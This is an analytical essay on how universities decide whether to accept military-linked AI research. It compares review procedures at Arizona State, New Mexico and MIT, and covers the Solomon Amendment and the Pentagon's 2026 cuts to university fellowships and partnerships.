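A laboratory that uses Claude only to write code can switch to another model in a few days, but one that studies Claude cannot. A doctoral student who has spent a year measuring how often Claude gives in to users who are wrong cannot finish the measurements with another company's model. If a Pentagon-funded group comparing the leading models lost access to Claude, it would have to leave Claude out, and its readers would learn less.

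The company can cause the same interruption by itself. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about 100 papers. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers who applied. Without that exception, nobody could have repeated the experiments in those papers.

Law firms have told contractors to plan for this. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* recommends that they document their move to other models and check that each replacement meets their own limits on surveillance and weapons. A laboratory can also run its main experiments on a second, open-weight model, which it can download and keep. This helps the laboratory repeat its work but does less to protect its access to the most capable systems, because open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones.

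Software that a university laboratory develops for the Pentagon poses less of this risk to the Pentagon, which would have broad rights to keep and alter the model even if the professors later objected. Anthropic, by contrast, sold access to a product that it had developed with its own money and continued to retrain. But the appeals court's reading covers "any person", so a university that supplied a model trained to refuse certain military tasks might also qualify as a risk.

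### Military money through a company

A university can work on military AI as a company's subcontractor, without a Pentagon grant. If a university that bans weapons work agreed to improve a model under a contract with Hegseth's "any lawful use" wording, it could not limit what the military did with the result. It would face the same choice Anthropic faced, with much less money for a court fight.

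A gift is harder to classify. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon on the same day that the government broke with Anthropic. If a professor uses a gift from OpenAI to make its models more reliable, the military may benefit along with hospitals and schools. But the gift carries no military condition, and nobody can tell which of the company's customers paid for it. Refusing it because the military might benefit would mean refusing gifts from almost every large AI company, including Anthropic, which, with two exceptions, was willing to support intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

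Federal statistics on Pentagon funding would not show a gift from a company that also sells to the military. A university that wants to know how much of its work serves the Pentagon would therefore have to ask its company sponsors what each project is for and whether a government contract pays for it.

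## Who decides which sponsors and contracts a university accepts?

A university's research office accepts most contracts without asking what the sponsor wants the results for. Faculty committees usually see only unusual cases, such as secret projects, and administrators can overrule them. Sponsors can also refuse to work with a university. In 2026 the Pentagon ended officer fellowships at 13 American universities and colleges and closed a partnership with Brown University, though neither decision, as announced, cancelled research grants.

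### Who can refuse, and what they see

Professors make the earliest decision when they choose not to apply for a grant. In The Dartmouth's *Grants limited to publishable work* (2009), a college official named Wybourne said that professors knew Dartmouth's rule on publication and "won't apply for certain types of grants that are restricted". Counts of refused projects leave out work that professors never proposed, as they also do under German civil clauses.

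The research office then checks the proposal and negotiates the contract. It normally sees more of the paperwork than anyone else on campus, but its staff mostly look for particular clauses. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, *Restricted and Proprietary* (2023) tells staff to identify terms that would hide the contract's existence, the sponsor's identity or the project's purpose, or limit who may take part. Harvard University says that the professor must approve any terms on confidential information or the sponsor's review of papers before the university signs, and that the research office records exceptions to the publication policy.

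Some offices also screen research for its purpose. The University of Kansas prohibits research whose intended results could destroy or incapacitate human life. In *Classified Research and the Open University*, the university's research chief, Roberts, described a new professor's proposal called "The KILL Missile System", whose title alone raised concern. If the professor had called it "Robust Guidance Under Uncertainty", the staff would have needed to understand the engineering to see the problem.

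Faculty committees generally depend on what the applicant tells them. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* requires a researcher who wants an unusual exception to the publication rules to summarise the project, explain its academic value and public benefit, and give assurances that it is unlikely to delay students' graduation. The research office checks for regulatory problems before a committee made up mainly of professors considers the request.

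A faculty senate usually writes or amends the rules and leaves decisions about individual contracts to others. At the University of Illinois, the research vice president's office proposed letting each campus's vice chancellor for research accept classified contracts after a security review. Roy Campbell, a computer scientist who chaired the senate's executive committee, wanted any new policy to identify who would approve and oversee projects, according to the University of Illinois' *Campus committee to review classified research policy*. The campus's existing policy dated from 1968.

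Presidents and trustees have final authority but rarely read ordinary contracts. They mostly decide matters that are large or politically difficult, as Michigan's regents did when they approved the computing centre for Los Alamos.

### Arizona State's two bodies

Arizona State has one of the more detailed procedures for secret research. It adopted the rule in 1986 and last revised it on March 1, 2026. Under Arizona State University's *Classified Research* (1986), a proposal for classified work on campus goes through four steps:

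1. A committee of five professors receives the details of the project, except for the classified information. The president of the University Senate appoints the members after consulting the executive vice president for research.
2. The committee decides whether the project meets all five of the university's conditions. It must need facilities or people that only Arizona State has, and it must be a critical public service during an emergency. Students may not work on it towards a degree, and it may not count towards anyone's promotion. Other researchers must also keep adequate access to the equipment they use.
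3. The committee sends its recommendation to the executive vice president, who must explain in writing if the university decides not to follow it. The senate gets a copy.
4. A management group consisting of a regent, the university president, the executive vice president and the security officer must certify that the project meets the conditions before the university can sign.

The Arizona Board of Regents' *Contracts Involving Classified Material* (1983) requires every member of the management group to have a security clearance. The same group negotiates and administers the contracts, so the people who can see everything are also responsible for making the deal. The professors on the committee have less reason to want the deal, but they see only part of it. Because the secret part may contain the project's military purpose, the committee could approve something it would have opposed if it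 had known more.

The emergency condition, applied literally, would exclude most routine weapons research. But the rule covers only areas used for teaching and research with students, not off-campus work connected with consulting or leave. The committee must report its recommendations and the university's actions to the senate each year, so a formal refusal should leave a record. The rule does not require the university to publish a list of projects.

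### New Mexico's new policy

The University of New Mexico had not revised its policy on classified research since March 13, 1973, according to its *Proposed changes to E10* (2026). A faculty committee and the university's security officer drafted a new version to comply with federal law, and the university invited comments for a month. The Faculty Senate and the president approved it, and it took effect on May 26, 2026.

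Under the University of New Mexico's *Classified Research Policy* (2026), professors have a right to do classified research of their choice, but only at a government agency's facility and never on university property. Students may not use classified data in a thesis, and professors may not use it in publications or teaching.

The sponsored projects office sends a classified contract to the security officer for review before the university signs. The security officer enforces federal security rules, such as those on clearances and storage. No committee of professors reviews the project, and the procedure does not require anyone to assess its purpose or its value to the university. People who disagree about how the policy applies can appeal to the provost, then the president and finally the regents, who hear appeals only in extraordinary cases. The policy requires records of security violations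 but not of projects that the university turned down.

New Mexico's rule is simpler than Arizona State's. It keeps secret work physically away from students and protects openness on campus fairly well. But a professor could spend years on secret weapons research without any colleague getting a chance to object, because the policy treats the choice to do that research as part of academic freedom.

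### MIT's provost and the 2002 report

MIT's rule for campus research, as Chan and colleagues reprinted it in 2002, requires the provost's approval for any project that would classify the work, its results or its source of money, or otherwise restrict publication or access. The provost must seek the Faculty Policy Committee's advice and tell it about every approval. MIT allows exceptions only if the work is crucial to its educational mission and demonstrably necessary for the national good. MIT's *Working with International Staff and Students* still includes this test.

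Chan and colleagues, a committee of five professors, reviewed MIT's rule against classified research on campus after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when some federal agencies wanted universities to control unclassified research that officials considered "sensitive". They found that the provost had granted no exceptions since 1975. They recommended that MIT keep classified research off campus, not require any student to have a security clearance for a thesis, and refuse any document marked "sensitive" or "no foreign nationals".

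The committee's chair, Widnall, told Congress that the members supported classified research off campus on any topic within MIT's expertise, provided the campus itself stayed open. In 2002 the professors on the committee recommended that MIT hold clearances for faculty who needed them and provide secure rooms at Lincoln Laboratory or the Draper Laboratory, which MIT had given up in 1973 because of its weapons work.

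Chan and colleagues also thought the Faculty Policy Committee could not give the subject enough attention. They proposed a new standing committee to track federal rules, review exceptions and look into unwritten understandings between professors and sponsors, which a contracts office cannot catch because they never appear in a contract. Unlike the committee that had delayed a missile contract at MIT in 1970, this one would have judged the openness of research but not its purpose.

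The lack of approvals after 1975 is weaker evidence than it appears. The rule requires the provost to report approvals but not refusals, so the figure does not show how many professors asked. Some may have taken their projects to Lincoln, which the rule does not cover. Some evidence suggests that universities turned money away. *Security versus Openness*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that discusses MIT's policy, reported the return of several federal grants or contracts that would have allowed access only to American citizens.

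Today MIT's process starts with the professor. MIT's *Export Control Compliance*, an undated training presentation, lists questions for every proposal, including whether the researchers will receive non-public material and whether the sponsor wants to limit publication or participation by nationality. The research administration office then negotiates the contract. Under MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support*, updated in May 2024, the office must refuse clauses that would jeopardise the research environment unless MIT grants an exception. A proposal also needs a department willing to supervise it, enough staff and space, and a place in a balanced research programme, but none of these criteria concerns military use.

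MIT considers military links when a partner is Chinese. A 2022 MIT report advised against relationships with companies involved in China's military or government intelligence, and against research with Chinese defence universities, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). MIT evidently thinks a university can judge who will benefit from its work, at least when the beneficiary is a foreign military.

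### How the three compare

The table compares what the written rules require.

| Question | Arizona State | New Mexico | MIT campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which projects get special review? | Classified work on campus | Classified contracts, for work done off campus | Projects with limits on publication or access |
| Who sees the contract? | The management group; professors see the unclassified details | The sponsored projects office and the security officer | The research administration office; the provost decides on exceptions |
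| Must the university publish a list of projects? | No, but the senate gets a yearly report | No | No, but a faculty committee hears of exceptions |
| Must it record refusals? | Yes, through the committee's yearly report | No | No |
| Who can overrule? | The administration, with a written explanation | The provost, then the president, then the regents | The provost can reject the committee's advice |

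None of these procedures specifically covers model weights or the military's later use of an AI system. MIT's come closest, because they address data. MIT says its risk questions, which appear to be for foreign partnerships, cover biometric, genetic or other datasets whose origin does not meet its standards on ethics and consent.

Suppose a professor wants to adapt an open AI model to find air-defence radars in public satellite images. The Air Force will receive the weights, and the professor can publish everything. Arizona State and New Mexico would not send this project through their special reviews because it is not classified, and MIT's research office would find no restrictive clause in the contract. But Arizona State's committee would review a classified campus study of military pensions. The radar project would contribute much more directly to an attack, and an air force could retrain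 the weights for other targets without asking the university.

Kansas's rule on research that could destroy human life might apply to the radar project, but only if someone read the proposal with that question in mind. The contract might not include how the Air Force plans to use the weights.

### Recruiters and the Solomon Amendment

The government can put pressure on a whole university, beyond the terms of any one contract. The Solomon Amendment, which Congress first passed in 1994, originally denied Pentagon money to universities that kept military recruiters off campus. Congress later extended it to money from several other departments, including health and education, but exempted student aid. Since 2004 universities have had to give military recruiters at least the same access as any other employer. If one school within a university breaks the rule, the whole university can lose the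 money.

This gave the Pentagon power well beyond its own budget. The health department provides more than three times as much university research funding as the Pentagon does, so a university with no military grants could still lose its medical research funding by excluding military recruiters.

Law schools fought the amendment because many refused to help employers that discriminated against gay people, and the military then discharged openly gay service members. In 2002 Harvard Law School dropped its restrictions on military recruiters after the Air Force told the university it risked about $328 million in federal money. An association of law schools and professors sued, arguing that the law made them help spread a message they rejected.

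In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Solomon Amendment, with one justice not taking part. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress could have directly required schools to give military recruiters access under its power to raise armies, so it could also make access a condition of funding. He wrote that the law governed what schools did and left them free to criticise the military. He added that students would understand that hosting a recruiter did not mean agreeing with the employer.

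The Solomon Amendment does not require a university to accept military research. A university could refuse every Pentagon grant and still comply by allowing recruiters and officer training on campus. But the ruling in Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006) confirmed that the government could use money for cancer research to influence a university's dealings with the military.

### The Pentagon chooses its universities

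On February 6, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended graduate-level military courses, fellowships and certificate programmes at Harvard, starting the next academic year. Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Military to Sever Some Academic Ties with Harvard, Hegseth Says* reported that the decision did not appear to affect the university's 103 undergraduate officer trainees. On February 27, Hegseth cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions. According to the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), Harvard lost 21 fellows, MIT seven and Carnegie Mellon five. In all, 13 American universities and colleges lost 66 fellowships, and the rest were at a Johns Hopkins graduate school, a Canadian university and seven think tanks.

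Chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell (2026) said in a statement that the programmes weakened critical thinking, had significant links with adversaries or failed to provide a rigorous education. Hegseth's memorandum listed 21 possible replacements, including Arizona State and the University of Michigan. One criterion was "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department".

That criterion is hard to reconcile with the 2006 ruling, which relied partly on universities' freedom to object. But the Pentagon has wide discretion over where its officers study, and losing a few fellows does a university little harm. The criterion would do more harm if officials used it to award research grants. Hegseth did not mention research grants in his memorandum, nor did Parnell in his statement.

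The government froze much of Harvard's federal research money in a separate dispute. Harvard won court orders declaring the freeze unlawful, and the government appealed, according to *Pentagon cuts ties with Harvard, ending military training and fellowships* (2026), from the online tracker The Standing. Harvard received about $300 million from the Pentagon between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, according to Higher Ed Dive.

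Carrie Lee, who used to teach at a military college, told NOTUS that the Pentagon was "cutting itself off from a major engine of research" while it adopted AI. That is an overstatement if she meant university laboratories, since the memorandum did not affect grants. Ma (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* that the excluded universities included the military's partners on AI and space. The Pentagon's future commanders do lose contact with the people who build the technology. MIT and Carnegie Mellon, both large recipients of Pentagon research money, hosted 12 of the cancelled fellowships.

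Professors at the University of Michigan opposed hosting the military fellows that other universities had lost. On April 30 the University Senate voted 1,440 to 413, with 483 abstentions, to ask the university to publicly reject the programme "under this administration". The *Resolution to Reject Collaboration with the Senior Service College Fellowship Program* (2026) accused Hegseth's department of illegal conduct and of waging war on Iran without congressional authorisation. It also objected to his treatment of Black and female officers. The professors said they were still ready to educate military officers to the university's own standards. They opposed Hegseth's conditions and did not vote on military research.

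The resolution was a request that the university's administration and regents could ignore. In July the Pentagon picked the University of North Carolina and Virginia Tech as the first replacements and said it would announce more (Swai, 2026, *Hegseth turns to University of North Carolina, Virginia Tech*). The resolution may have made Michigan a less likely choice, since public opposition was one of the criteria, but the Pentagon could also have preferred the other two for their long military traditions.

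The break with Brown did involve research. In October 2026 the Pentagon ended a partnership between the university and the Naval War College, both in Rhode Island, that had covered national security research, teaching and fellowships since 2014. Hegseth announced the decision in a speech on November 9. *DOD Ends Partnership Between Brown, Naval War College* (Blake, 2026) reports that he said only Brown was more ideologically biased than Harvard and Columbia. He argued that such partnerships had made military colleges "dangerously civilianized".

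Brown's spokesman, Brian Clark, told Blake that it was unclear how far the two institutions could continue to work together, and that Brown hoped to maintain the collaborations. The announcement concerned joint work with one military college and did not cancel Brown professors' grants from Pentagon research offices.

### What would let a university refuse?

In 1969 universities were cutting ties with the Pentagon, which was trying to keep the work going. MIT and Stanford could try to set terms because the military wanted the results. In 2026 the Pentagon chose which relationships to end, and Brown asked to continue. A faculty vote against the military is a weaker threat when the Pentagon is already looking for reasons to leave.

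A university's finances affect how freely it can refuse a contract. Georgia Tech gets most of its federal research money from the Pentagon and Michigan gets little, so a reviewer at Georgia Tech would be more discouraged by the loss of one contract than a reviewer at Michigan. But a small Pentagon share gives little protection if the government links military demands to civilian grants. The Solomon Amendment did this to get military recruiters onto campuses. According to *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026), the Pentagon did the same when it ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships, using a list of institutions that an association of universities had helped to develop.

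Reviewers also need some independence from the people who want the contract. Arizona State's executive vice president for research helps choose the faculty committee, receives its recommendation and belongs to the group that makes the deal. The duty to explain in writing any decision to overrule the committee is a modest check, but professors can use it to start a debate in the senate. New Mexico's security officer has no comparable duty, and MIT's provost has to tell a faculty committee only about approvals.

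Universities have sometimes successfully resisted a sponsor's terms by acting together. In 1984 the Pentagon proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict the publication of some unclassified findings. Chan and colleagues recount that the presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House that their universities would not do the research on those terms. The Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, sided with them, and President Reagan's 1985 directive settled the matter largely in the universities' favour.

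The three presidents had several advantages. The Pentagon wanted research from their universities, the rule they opposed threatened every campus, and they objected before any of them had signed. DeLauer already knew the universities' case well because he and Stanford's president led a joint forum on such disputes. The 30 universities audited in 2026 had only two weeks and no public list of names, which made it harder for them to refuse together.
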